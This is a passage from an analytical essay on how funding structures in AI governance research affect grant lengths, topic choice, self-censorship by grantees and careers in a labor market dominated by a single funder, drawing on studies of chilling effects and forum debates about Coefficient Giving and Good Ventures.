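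These studies don't track changes in topic, but a funding gap could easily cause one. If the political scientist's assistant is the only person on the project who reads Korean, and leaves during a two-month delay, the project will compare nine countries instead of ten. A director who expects gaps also has reason to avoid projects that depend on one person's rare skills.

### Grant lengths in AI governance

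In its call on AI governance, Coefficient Giving said it typically preferred to start with a grant of one to two years, worth between $200,000 and $2 million a year. It would consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, once it had more evidence that the project was succeeding. If clear evidence came early, the funder might add money before the first grant ended. Established organizations can get longer commitments, such as Epoch AI's three-year renewal.

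The possibility of extra money helps a group whose project is going well, but it also gives new grantees another reason to choose work that shows results quickly. The deadline may be looser than in the invented example. If the funder needs three months to decide and a policy report takes three months to write, a one-year grant leaves six months for research and a two-year grant leaves 18. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also talk to grantees during the grant, so they can learn that a slow study is promising before it is finished. They will probably judge this better on subjects they know well.

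Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for general support, which would otherwise seem to solve the problem, and expected an organization's future plans "to closely align with its own previous successful work." It advised organizations whose plans diverged significantly to apply for a project grant instead. This is understandable, since a funder that gives unrestricted money has little to go on except the organization's past work.

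But the rule makes unrestricted money hardest to get for organizations that want to change direction. A think tank known for testing advanced models might now want to study how welfare offices use ordinary ones. It would have to seek a project grant, and the call excluded projects without major relevance to catastrophic risks. It could keep its general support by continuing to test models and spend some of that money on studying welfare offices, but the next renewal would come up in a year or two.

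Coefficient Giving could check its own records for the effect of renewal deadlines. If the deadlines matter, grantees would be expected to start slow projects soon after a renewal and favor quick ones as the next decision approaches. If the timing of both kinds is unrelated to renewal dates, the deadlines probably have little influence. An organization with several overlapping grants would be a useful comparison, because its future doesn't depend on a single renewal decision.

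### When the donor changes course

A grantee can do good work and still lose its funding because the donor gets into trouble. This happened to grantees of the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched with colleagues in early 2022. The fund paid for work on AI risk, among other things, and for some months the field seemed to have a second very large funder. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. The managers of the bankruptcy later asked some grantees to return money they had already received.

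In mid-2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller causes, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Together these causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. It said it wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and said that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

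In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed this. It became willing to support research on the moral status of AI systems, and to consider a wider range of right-of-center work on AI policy, case by case. The second change suggests that some AI governance proposals had previously faced an obstacle unrelated to the quality of the work. The reversal came too late to prevent a gap in funding of at least half a year for someone whose grant had ended in early 2025.

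Applicants to Coefficient Giving's call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning had even less warning. Coefficient Giving had planned to award about $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants lasting from six months to two years. It stopped accepting proposals on 7 February 2026 and announced on 25 February that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It contacted all the applicants and continued to evaluate their proposals, but expected to fund fewer of them than it had announced, even though the proposals hadn't changed.

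Such events give researchers a reason to stay close to a donor's main interests. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the foundation will stop funding a central subject before the next renewal, and a 20 percent chance that it will stop funding a marginal one. The desk study, which had an 80 percent chance of renewal, now has a 78 percent chance if its subject is central (0.98 × 0.80) and 64 percent if it is marginal (0.80 × 0.80). A cautious researcher would choose a more central subject even if the foundation never told her to. She might also become more careful about what she says in public.

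Nobody seems to have measured whether grantees in AI governance responded this way. Good Ventures didn't leave any of its main causes in 2024, and Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has since grown quickly, so researchers working on a central subject may feel safer than before. Others may have looked for a second donor in response to these events, which would make them less dependent on the first.

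### Reasons to keep grants short

A short first grant lets a funder learn which groups to support. Suppose a funder can pay for a total of 80 years of work by new research groups, and half of new groups turn out to be good. If it gives every group four years, it can support 20 groups, 10 of them good. If it instead gives every group one year, and three more years only to the good ones, it can start 32 groups and keep 16 good ones (32 + 16 × 3 = 80), which is 60 percent more good groups for the same money.

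That calculation assumes the funder can recognize a good group after a year. If half of the good groups are doing slow work and have nothing to show by then, the funder would support five slow but good groups for the full term with four-year grants, but with one-year grants it would start eight and drop them all. It could use the savings to start more groups, but it would drop the slow ones among those too.

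Some theorists nevertheless think this is the best way to find breakthroughs. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder does best by starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers propose what they expect a funder to support, and few will propose a ten-year idea to someone who will judge it after one year. This is a good objection, though it matters less in a field where most useful projects take a few months.

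A funder also needs to be able to stop funding a grantee. Some grantees do poor work, and a funder that had made a long commitment would have to keep paying for it while better applicants went without. Even the Howard Hughes institute, a patient funder, ended more than a quarter of the appointments that reached a second review. In AI governance, a grantmaker may also come to think that a project is doing harm, and the subject changes so fast that a five-year research plan could be out of date after two years.

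Short grants may even help unusual researchers get started. Coefficient Giving said it was open to people without a research track record if their project was especially promising and well planned. A funder is more likely to take that chance when it commits to only a year or two. If it had to promise five years up front, it would probably choose people it already knew, and the political scientist might not have received a grant.

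## Topics and criticisms researchers avoid because of how a funder might react

Partway through her second grant, the political scientist finds a mistake in a well-known report on how governments should buy AI systems. The foundation paid for the report, and its grantmakers often recommend it. She could explain the mistake in a short paper. Nobody at the foundation has discouraged her from criticizing its work, and the staff say they like disagreement. But she can't think of anyone in her position who has done it, and her grant comes up for renewal in the spring. She has plenty of other topics, so she writes about one of those instead.

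Anticipatory self-censorship means avoiding a topic, claim or criticism because of how a funder might react, without any warning from the funder. A call for proposals tells applicants what the funder wants, but here researchers respond to a view the funder hasn't expressed and may not even hold. In Times Higher Education's *‘Passive suppression’ eroding academic freedom, ERC head warns* (2026), Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, describes a broader version of the problem. She says no one needs to dismiss a scholar or ban a topic, "yet the behaviour of researchers adjusts." She gives the example of postdocs who add a line about curing cancer to their grant proposals. Outsiders can notice an added line more easily than a paper that someone decided not to write.

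### Why people stay well inside limits they can't see

Suppose a political scientist is deciding whether to publish a paper about a mistake in a report. The paper would be worth $2,000 to her, in reputation and invitations, and $50,000 to everyone else who relies on the report. Losing her next grant would cost her $200,000. If she counts only her own gain, she should publish only if the paper raises her chance of losing the grant by less than 1 percentage point. If she could collect the whole $52,000, she would accept an increase of up to 26 points. The field should want her to accept an even greater risk, since the foundation would presumably give the grant to someone else.

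She doesn't know the real risk. It may be zero, but she can't easily rule out 2 or 3 percent, which is already too much for her. Ozzie Gooen (2023) uses a similar figure for ordinary employees in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, asking whether an honest criticism of management is worth a roughly 3 percent chance of resentment. If she underestimates the risk, she could lose a job, which is much worse than not writing a paper that nobody is expecting. So she has good reason to stay well inside whatever limit the foundation has, even if she thinks its staff are decent people.

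Experience could correct her guess if enough people criticized the funder. But one critic keeping a grant is weak evidence, because even if criticism added a 5 percent risk of losing it, 19 critics out of 20 would keep theirs. She would need to see about 59 critics in a row keep their grants to rule out a 5 percent risk with 95 percent confidence (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). To rule out a 1 percent risk, which is her own threshold, she would need to see about 299. Both figures assume that nobody loses a grant for any other reason. Such losses would make the added risk harder to estimate. If nearly everyone in a small field makes the same calculation and stays quiet, she will never see even 59 critics.

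The critics a researcher does see may also be a poor guide to her own risk. Gooen thinks the loudest critics of effective altruism's leaders tend to have less to lose and to know less about the details. If a tenured professor attacks a foundation and suffers no harm, that doesn't show what would happen to someone whose salary the foundation pays.

Researchers' silence also misleads the funder. A commenter on Gooen's post pointed out that people who control money mostly work with people who agree with them and feel safe enough to push back on small things. The funder hears this pushback and concludes that everyone speaks freely. People with deeper disagreements say nothing, so the funder also concludes that few such people exist.

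*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a harsher situation, in which an authority punishes dissent. Individuals decide how much dissent to express based on the punishment they expect, while the authority adjusts its policy to keep both dissent and the burden of punishing people low. For any population, some policy would silence everyone. But whether a moderate authority ever reaches such a policy, and how fast, depends heavily on how much punishment people will endure for dissenting early on, since early defiance can deter it from going further.

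The model only partly fits a foundation that wants honest advice, because such a foundation isn't trying to silence anyone. Early critics would still matter a great deal, but for a different reason. Their experience would show everyone else where the foundation's limits are, and the foundation would learn what people had been keeping from it.

### What economists did when the government flagged words

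The best measurements of this avoidance come from a case where the threat was much more open. In early 2025, US federal agencies began to scrutinize grants and applications that contained words such as "diversity," "transgender" and "climate change." By January 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American research outside medicine, had canceled or suspended 1,996 grants. Some researchers quickly became cautious. Science's *Trump's 'fear factor'* (2025) describes how Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist at George Washington University, quietly announced a new program to advise scientists and journalists facing harassment. Tromble feared that attention would put the program's funding at risk, even though its purpose was to reach people who needed help.

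Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, tested whether economists also changed their research. Economists usually circulate working papers long before journals publish them, so changes in their research appear within months, before journal editors are involved. Rohner and colleagues collected all 14,412 working papers that two large research networks released from 2020 to 2025. They searched the abstracts for 174 flagged terms from a *New York Times* list, plus variants such as British spellings.

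Many of the flagged words also have technical meanings in economics. "Equity" can mean shares in a company, and "bias" can mean a statistical error. An AI model therefore classified the flagged words in each abstract as concerning gender, race, the environment, economic inequality or something else. About 14 percent of the papers used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment.

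Rohner and colleagues then split American universities by how much of their research money came from the NSF. Before 2025, use of these words had followed similar trends at more and less dependent universities. After the list appeared, the share of papers using a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities compared with the others. This was roughly half of their earlier share of around 15 percent. Comparisons with British economists gave similar results.

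Three further results help to explain the fall:

- **The NSF's own grantees don't account for it.** When Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged NSF money, the estimate hardly moved (from 7.1 to 7.3 points in the sample they used for this check). The government's rules covered grant documents and not working papers, so these economists were changing work that the rules didn't touch.
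- **Individual economists seem to have changed.** Comparing each economist's papers before and after the list gives a fall of 4.6 points. This is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059), so part of the larger figure may come from a change in who was publishing.
- **Papers on economic inequality didn't change.** "Inequality" was on the list too, but Rohner and colleagues regard it as further from the government's main targets. Economists apparently responded to what they thought officials disliked and not simply to the list.

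The result depends on the AI model's sorting of the words by meaning. When Rohner and colleagues counted any flagged word in any sense, the fall across papers was 3.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. That isn't surprising, since the list includes words like "status" and "political."

It's also uncertain how much the research itself changed. The largest fall, 10.8 points, came between the last half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and few economists can plan and finish a new study in six months. Some probably reworded an abstract, dropped a section on women, or delayed a paper. The full texts also show a decline, though the estimate is less precise. Papers didn't get noticeably shorter, and economists didn't release noticeably fewer of them.

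*A natural experiment in economics* (2026), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, offers a different reading. It accepts that some scholars felt threatened, but argues that there was also a lot of "removing incentives for pandering." On this view, economists had been adding gender or climate to their papers because earlier funders liked those subjects, and stopped when the incentive was gone. Rohner and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether scholars were already censoring themselves before 2025, or in which direction. Both readings imply that a funder's preferences affected what economists wrote, but they differ on whether the distortion came before 2025 or after.

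A newer version of the study, from November 2026, measures universities' reliance on federal money in general. This is a better measure, because a university with a large medical school can get little from the NSF and still depend on federal funding. The pattern holds, even when Rohner and colleagues adjust for universities' financial distress, but their conclusion is more cautious. They first wrote that only self-censorship could explain the sudden fall in work that had no NSF funding. They now write that it may explain the fall better than canceled grants do.

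The economists were responding to a government that had published its dislikes and was canceling grants. Coefficient Giving has no list of forbidden words and can't threaten a whole university, so we can't infer from the economists' response how researchers react to a vague worry about a friendly foundation. But most of these economists had university salaries and good prospects elsewhere, and Rohner and colleagues found no clear difference between senior and junior authors. Since people this secure adjusted work that the rules didn't cover, researchers on short grants probably do so at least sometimes.

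### When the funder was on the researchers' side

An earlier American case is closer to the situation in AI governance, because the funder defended its grantees and nobody lost a grant. In July 2003 a congressman proposed canceling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior, and the House of Representatives rejected the proposal by only two votes. That October a congressional aide sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sex, drug use and HIV. The politicians involved said the list was the wrong document and asked NIH to ignore it. NIH reviewed every grant anyway and told Congress that all of them were scientifically sound.

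For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the targeted researchers and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 answered. Of those, 51 percent said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay," "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk.'" Most of them considered these changes cosmetic.

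About a quarter went further. Seven percent redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, for instance by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Another 17 percent, or about 14 people, dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of them left academic research. Others became more determined, and 10 percent said they had felt proud to be on the list, although some of them also censored themselves.

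Over half of the respondents thought that NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behavior, but only a third thought that their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they expected their precautions to protect them. If so, winning a grant would not show them whether the precautions had been necessary. A researcher who deletes the word "bathhouses" from an application and gets the grant will probably delete it again next time, whether or not any reviewer would have objected.

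NIH's staff encouraged some of this. The researchers said program officers often recommended removing the words, presumably to shield them from the next keyword search. A few said the suggestions went beyond wording and could amount to proposing a different project. Well-meant advice about what might cause trouble can therefore spread caution that the funder doesn't want.

The researchers also had no good alternative to NIH. A quarter said the controversy had made them more likely to look for money elsewhere, but all but eight of the 82 had already applied to NIH again. In interviews, they explained that only federal grants could pay for studies on the scale they wanted, so they preferred sending NIH a safer proposal to sending a small foundation a franker one. Researchers in AI governance face much the same choice if Coefficient Giving is the only funder that could pay for their work.

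Kempner doesn't claim to prove that the controversy caused any of this. The researchers were recalling events from two or three years before, and many other things had happened in their careers since. The study had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't on the list. Although the funder stood by the listed researchers, politicians had attacked them by name, which is a much stronger warning than the political scientist got.

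### Fear of funders in existential risk research

In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of research on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous method and relied too much on one school of thought. They said they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. They wrote 28 versions and had more than 20 people review the paper, about half of whom they chose because they expected skepticism.

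Senior scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticizing central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer and Kemp, some of these scholars tried to stop the two from publishing their paper, largely for fear of offending funders. Others privately thanked them for saying things they wouldn't have dared to write themselves. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears were justified.

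One of the first replies came from a prominent figure in the movement, who offered to help fund more criticism of this kind. Another came from someone who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy and had spent years around the movement's leaders and donors. This commenter found it inconceivable that Open Philanthropy would punish an institute over a single paper, because it had funded dozens of AI organizations whose researchers had surely written plenty that its staff disagreed with. One author's institute had received a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants. The other's didn't appear in its grants database, so there was no funding to cut. The commenter had looked for a case of a funder punishing a critic and never found one.

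Cremer largely agreed. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found none of it convincing, and her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was more worried about people in the middle, who influenced junior researchers' jobs and acted as if the funder would react badly. She wrote that Open Philanthropy might be behaving perfectly well while researchers lower down did harm by acting on this assumption.

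This is a plausible account of how a funder can suppress criticism without wanting to or knowing about it. But it rests on private conversations that only one side has described. A senior colleague may also warn about funding to avoid saying that they find a paper weak or unfair to their friends. No public evidence shows whether that happened here, and the junior researcher hears the same warning in either case.

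The argument came up again in 2023, after FTX's collapse left the movement even more dependent on one source of money. Gooen wrote that for people who don't know the funders well, upsetting one "can feel like a lifetime ban" from the movement's senior jobs. Gooen had worked in grantmaking, knew many of the funders personally and respected most of them, but still found them intimidating.

Commenters on Gooen's post disagreed about how serious the problem was. One said that objecting to longtermist projects brought "little to gain, but potentially much to lose," and knew many people who doubted longtermism but kept quiet, which the commenter thought was sensible. Another, who writes a critical blog called *Ineffective Altruism*, said they were regularly invited to speak at the movement's events and found it more open than many other intellectual communities. A third thought that the AI safety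 community mostly ignored critics. If so, critics might stay silent even if they weren't afraid, because few people will spend a month on a paper that nobody answers.

In another post that year, a software engineer working for the movement argued that people overestimated the danger and should speak up even if it cost them funding. The argument was partly practical, since others can respond to a funder who punishes criticism only if they can see both the criticism and the refusal of funding. The engineer also admitted that they could easily return to industry.

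A commenter who had once attributed such fears to social anxiety described being promptly rejected for a job at an openly longtermist organization. The commenter had published a critique of longtermism, and the organization rejected the application because the commenter wasn't convinced by longtermism. The commenter thought this was perfectly fair, and an organization can reasonably want staff who share its purpose. But the commenter no longer found the fears so irrational, particularly for people whose whole income came from the movement. It makes little difference to a researcher deciding whether to publish if a refusal is a punishment or an honest judgment of fit.

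A former funder who joined the discussion thought Open Philanthropy was more transparent and more open to criticism than almost any other philanthropy, but people were still intimidated. About ten people had recently published a long critique of effective altruism anonymously. The former funder also wondered why nobody seemed to have asked about a $70 million grant to the Gates Foundation, which was far richer than Open Philanthropy. There might be a good answer, but the only criticism of that grant program the former funder had seen came from someone at another foundation, who didn't need Open Philanthropy's money.

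### Limits that outsiders have to guess

The November 2024 exchange between Luke Muehlhauser and Oliver Habryka shows how a funder's limits can be unclear even when its staff try to be open. In the post that began the exchange, Muehlhauser wrote that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy. He said it had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about basic premises, including whether AI poses any risk of global catastrophe. He also wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why it had declined to fund something were wrong.

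That is strong evidence that the staff don't demand agreement. But a grant also needed a donor, and Good Ventures had its own preferences. When asked about this, Muehlhauser said Good Ventures had told his team it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy." He described the boundaries as "somewhat fuzzy" and said they might shift. The restriction was much narrower than Habryka had claimed earlier, when he said Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund any policy work even slightly right of center. Another commenter asked which kinds of advocacy Muehlhauser meant, but he had already warned that he wouldn't have much time for comments.

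Suppose 20 people are each thinking of starting a conservative group on AI policy, and the donor would decline to fund 4 of the groups. If the founders knew which 4, the other 16 could go ahead. But if they know only that some kinds of group are unwelcome, each may fear being one of the 4, and several of the 16 may decide to do something else.

Muehlhauser didn't think this mattered much. He said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, for such work, but his team had searched for years and found few projects that were good enough. Habryka saw a large deterrent to founders who might otherwise have worked with the political right. Both accounts could be true, because a founder who is put off by a guess about the donor never sends a proposal, and a grantmaker who receives few good proposals will reasonably conclude that good projects are rare. Muehlhauser's own explanation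 was that most people in the field are left of center and know few conservatives, which could also cause the shortage without anyone being afraid.

Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, but thought this was "much less true" of Good Ventures. He guessed that public criticism of Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through, and that criticism of Open Philanthropy could too, though much less. Muehlhauser, who replied to only a few of Habryka's points, didn't respond to this one.

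Habryka gave no example of a critic who had lost money this way, and has said that his own organization was cut off from the funding. He therefore has inside knowledge and a grievance, but also less to lose than most people by speaking, which fits Gooen's description of who criticizes funders in public. A grantee who reads the exchange learns that the staff tolerate criticism but the donor might not, and that nobody has said what criticism would go too far, so the cautious response is to avoid criticizing the donor at all.

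The donor had reasons for not drawing the line more clearly. *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, a podcast interview with Habryka, comes with a quotation, apparently from Moskovitz, about why he wouldn't explain particular decisions. Extra information gave people more to attack, he wrote, so "I'll choose to be less legible instead." That concern is understandable, but saying less also leaves grantees to guess more about where the line is.

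A funder's own staff can also end up guessing how the funder will react. In a 2024 forum discussion, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, based on what Habryka told him about people at Open Philanthropy. He said this was unintended and that he would try to reduce it. He was deferring to Habryka's impression, so this isn't independent evidence, but it shows that the person with the most power in the field at least believed he could have such an effect without intending it.

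### Why surveys and anecdotes mislead

Surveys may undercount self-censorship because the people who are most afraid may not answer. Three researchers told Kempner that they were declining to take part in the study because someone might subpoena the data, and losing people like them would make a survey understate self-censorship. Eight others were openly enthusiastic about the study, and their answers might make a survey overstate defiance or grievance.

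Open Philanthropy has used anonymous surveys, but the former funder doubted that they bring out what grantees really think. Useful criticism is usually specific, and specific criticism of one grant often reveals who wrote it. Grantees can safely tick a box that says "communication could be better," but the funder learns almost nothing from that.

As with changes of topic, those who do answer may be wrong about their own reasons, and might blame the funder for their not writing a paper that would have been weak anyway. Some caution is also harmless. For example, a researcher who checks a criticism twice because the grantmaker will read it closely has probably improved it.

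Anecdotes mislead in a different way. The commenter who looked for a punished critic found none, which is good evidence that open critics are not often punished, since years of intolerance would probably have produced at least one documented case. It is much weaker evidence that critics feel free, because if nearly everyone stays well inside the limits, there will be few punishments to document even under an intolerant funder. Stories of critics who prospered have a similar weakness, because people who expect to do badly tend not to become critics.

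Counting words in papers is a way to look for avoided topics without questioning researchers, but researchers can change their words without changing their work. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026), which compares NIH's 2003 review with its much harsher one in 2025, warns that official counts of research on minority groups could fall for this reason alone. Words can also change for reasons other than fear. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) looks at computer science after 2018, when governments began to treat scientific ties with China as a security risk, and finds that terms for technology with both civilian and military uses became 86 percent more common worldwide. A study claiming that scientists in China had grown cautious would have to show that their papers departed from that trend.

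### What a better test would look like

A good test for AI governance could follow the design of Rohner and colleagues and compare people paid by Coefficient Giving with people on university salaries, before and after an event that changed how risky a topic seemed. Two such events were Good Ventures' withdrawals in mid-2024 and its greater openness to right-of-center AI policy work in October 2025. The comparison could cover what both groups wrote around each date, including blog posts and talks. If the people paid by Coefficient Giving changed more, fear of the funder would be a likely reason.

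The most useful evidence would be work the funder didn't pay for. If grantees wrote more about conservative AI policy after October 2025 only in funded projects, the new money could explain it, but if they also wrote more about it in their spare time, they had probably been holding back. The main difficulty is that AI governance may have too few people in each group for a clear answer, whereas Rohner and colleagues had thousands of papers. The groups also differ in other ways, since academics and think tank staff write for different readers.

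A list experiment can protect survey respondents better than a promise of anonymity. Half of them see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the past two years," and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have left out a criticism because of how a funder might react." If the first half averages 1.9 and the second half 2.2, about 30 percent of people have left out a criticism for that reason, but nobody can tell who they are. With 200 people in each half, however, the margin of error would probably be around 20 percentage points either way, and few small fields could supply more respondents. The method also doesn't show what the criticisms were.

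Coefficient Giving could also examine whether the fear is justified. It could list the grantees who have publicly criticized it or its donors, match them with similar grantees who haven't, and let an outsider compare how often each group won renewal. Even a reassuring result would apply only to people who had dared to speak, and they may have been unusually secure or unusually good. To learn about the others, the funder could send a randomly chosen half of its grantees a plain statement of which disagreements have never counted against anyone, with the names of critics whose grants were renewed and who agree to be listed. It could then invite all of its grantees to submit criticism through an outside editor. If those who got the statement sent in a much larger number of serious criticisms, uncertainty about the funder had been keeping people quiet.

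## Careers that depend on one source of money

By the end of her second grant, the political scientist wants to go back to studying cities, so she looks for another job. An institute in London, a university center in Washington, and a small group that works on international agreements are all hiring. She finds that all three get most of their money from the foundation that pays her now. One director likes her idea about cities and asks whether she thinks the foundation would fund it.

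She works in a single-funder labor market, where most jobs depend, directly or through intermediaries, on one source of money. In a field with many funders, a researcher who loses a grant can take her question to an employer with a different funder. In her field, a new employer might offer her a better manager or a higher salary, but it would have to ask the same foundation to pay for the work on cities.

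Suppose five institutes each have a 40 percent chance of wanting to hire a researcher to study cities. If they decide independently, the chance that all five turn her down is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If they all follow one funder, which has a 40 percent chance of liking the subject, that chance rises to 60 percent. Real institutes fall somewhere in between, because a director with general support can hire people the funder wouldn't have chosen.

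The people who judge a researcher's work may depend on the same foundation she does. It may pay the salaries of the person who writes her job reference, the manager who interviews her and the scholar who reviews her next paper. This can affect their judgment even if they aren't thinking about the foundation. After years of working on the questions it funds, they can easily recognize good work on those questions, but they may be less sure how to judge a study of something else, such as cities.

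Employers also share recruiters. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs a headhunting service for organizations that work on transformative AI. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (De Santis, 2026) reports that the service ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 people. An AI system draws up a first list and a headhunter refines it. This may help employers find people they don't already know, but a candidate whom the service underrates could miss out at many organizations at once. The service has made a little over 40 placements since 2025, so its reach is modest so far.

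### How far the comparison with monopsony goes

Economists call a market with one main buyer a monopsony. The usual example is a town where the mine is the only employer. Suppose the mine pays ten miners $50,000 each and would have to offer $52,000 to attract an eleventh. If it must pay everyone the same, the eleventh miner costs $52,000 plus a $2,000 raise for each of the other ten, or $72,000. The mine won't hire someone who would add $65,000 to its income, even though that person would work for $52,000. So the mine employs fewer people, at lower pay, than it would if it had to compete for them.

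The mine is a poor comparison for a foundation's effect on pay. A foundation doesn't sell research for a profit, and it may want higher salaries to keep good people from leaving for AI companies. The institutes it supports compete with each other for staff. A lawyer or political scientist can also find work outside the field more easily than a miner can find another mine.

The comparison works better for research questions than for pay. With many funders, the political scientist might turn down a $95,000 job studying national governments and take a $70,000 job studying cities at a poorer institute. With one funder, she may not be able to study cities at any salary, because no employer has money for it. A dominant funder can therefore have a lot of power over what people study even if it has hardly any over what they earn.

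### How to estimate dependence

A funder's share of a field's money can understate how many jobs would be in danger if the funder left. In a hypothetical field of 100 posts that all cost the same, 50 are at institutes that get 80 percent of their budget from one funder, 20 are at institutes that get 50 percent from it, and 30 are at institutes that get nothing from it. The funder pays for 50 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5 = 50 posts, or half the field. But 70 posts are at institutes that would lose at least half of their budget if the funder left.

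| Posts | Funder's share of the budget | Posts it pays for | Budget lost if others replace a quarter of its money | Budget lost if others replace half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 30 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The estimate depends heavily on how much of the funder's money other donors would replace. If they replaced a quarter, only 50 posts would be at institutes that lost at least half their budget, and if they replaced half, none would be. The 50 percent threshold is also arbitrary, since an institute that loses 40 percent of its budget will probably lay people off.

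The number of posts exposed to the funder's decisions also depends on how it spreads its money. A funder that provides half of the field's money could pay half of every institute's budget, and then all 100 posts would be at institutes that could lose half their money. If it instead paid the whole budget of institutes with 50 posts and nothing elsewhere, only those 50 posts would be exposed, but their institutes could lose all their money.

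Moving to an independent institute would be hard for most people in this field. If a fifth of the 30 independent posts came open each year, the 70 people in exposed posts would have six openings to compete for. Independent reviewers would also be scarce. If editors picked panels of three reviewers at random from the 100 people, about 2.5 percent of panels would include no one from an exposed institute, and nearly 80 percent would have a majority from exposed institutes.

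An estimate should also include a funder's money that arrives through other funds. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that he is paying $29 million of the $63 million the fund recommended in its main 2026 round, or 46 percent. Suppose an institute gets half of its budget directly from Moskovitz's foundation and another fifth from this round. If his money makes up the same share of every grant in the round, he supplies 50 + 20 × 0.46, or about 59 percent, of the institute's budget.

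The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own evaluators. A researcher whose work doesn't appeal to Coefficient Giving's grantmakers may do better there, though she would still be at risk if Moskovitz lost his fortune or changed his mind about AI. It helps to estimate dependence on the donor separately from dependence on the people who choose the grants.

### The AI governance job market in 2025 and 2026

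AI governance is a small job market. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of about 500 full-time posts at 49 organizations that do non-technical AI safety work, including policy research, regulation and advocacy. The number had been growing by roughly 30 percent a year. A version of the count that lists each employer has 489 posts, of which 40 are at GovAI, 50 at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK AI Security Institute. The European and UK bodies and their American counterpart together account for 85 posts, or about 17 percent.

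These are estimates based largely on organizations' websites, and readers found both overcounts and undercounts. Someone from a Cambridge research center listed with 25 positions said perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. Another reader pointed out that many people work on AI safety at organizations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations. The list includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

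The result also depends on what counts as AI governance. Scholars who study hiring software or city procurement are part of the field in the broad sense, but a count of AI safety organizations leaves out most of their workplaces. Including these scholars would make the field look larger and less dependent on Coefficient Giving. People who want to study catastrophic risks at a think tank may therefore face a job market with a single funder, even though the wider field has many employers.

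A newcomer who read the 80,000 Hours job board in November 2026 would have seen far more openings at AI companies than at the institutes that study how to govern them. The board listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, counting safety, policy and security jobs together. The think tank RAND had seven openings and GovAI had six. The board also listed 26 American policy fellowships, 15 jobs in the US government and 14 in the UK government. Many of the company jobs were technical, and employers that are growing fast advertise more.

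The board covers only part of the job market, because its staff list only jobs that they think will do enough good. 80,000 Hours accepts in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that this leaves out some people's best opportunities. In July 2026 the staff also stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because they expect transformative AI soon. The board might well omit a job studying welfare software.

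Most institutes don't publish enough for an outsider to work out how much they depend on each funder. Coefficient Giving has supported several of the best-known ones. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support*, for example, records $2.9 million for salaries and other running costs at that think tank, but one funder's grant records don't show what other donors gave.

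Epoch AI is more open about its funding than most organizations. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. From June 2022 to October 2026 these add up to about $50.1 million, and $47.8 million of that, or 96 percent, came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's budget must be lower, since the total leaves out small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences donation of unknown size, and paid work for companies and governments. But unless the omitted income is very large, an Epoch researcher's job depends mostly on one funder.

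### What the alternatives depend on

Some researchers leave this market. In 2025, alumni of GovAI's programs went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. These jobs don't depend on Coefficient Giving, though each has its own limits.

The political scientist might get closer to her original question in a government job than at any think tank. In a city's procurement office, for example, she could watch officials buy software. But the office would decide what she worked on and might not let her publish, and a new government could close her unit. AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have also struggled to keep their staff, according to Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving.

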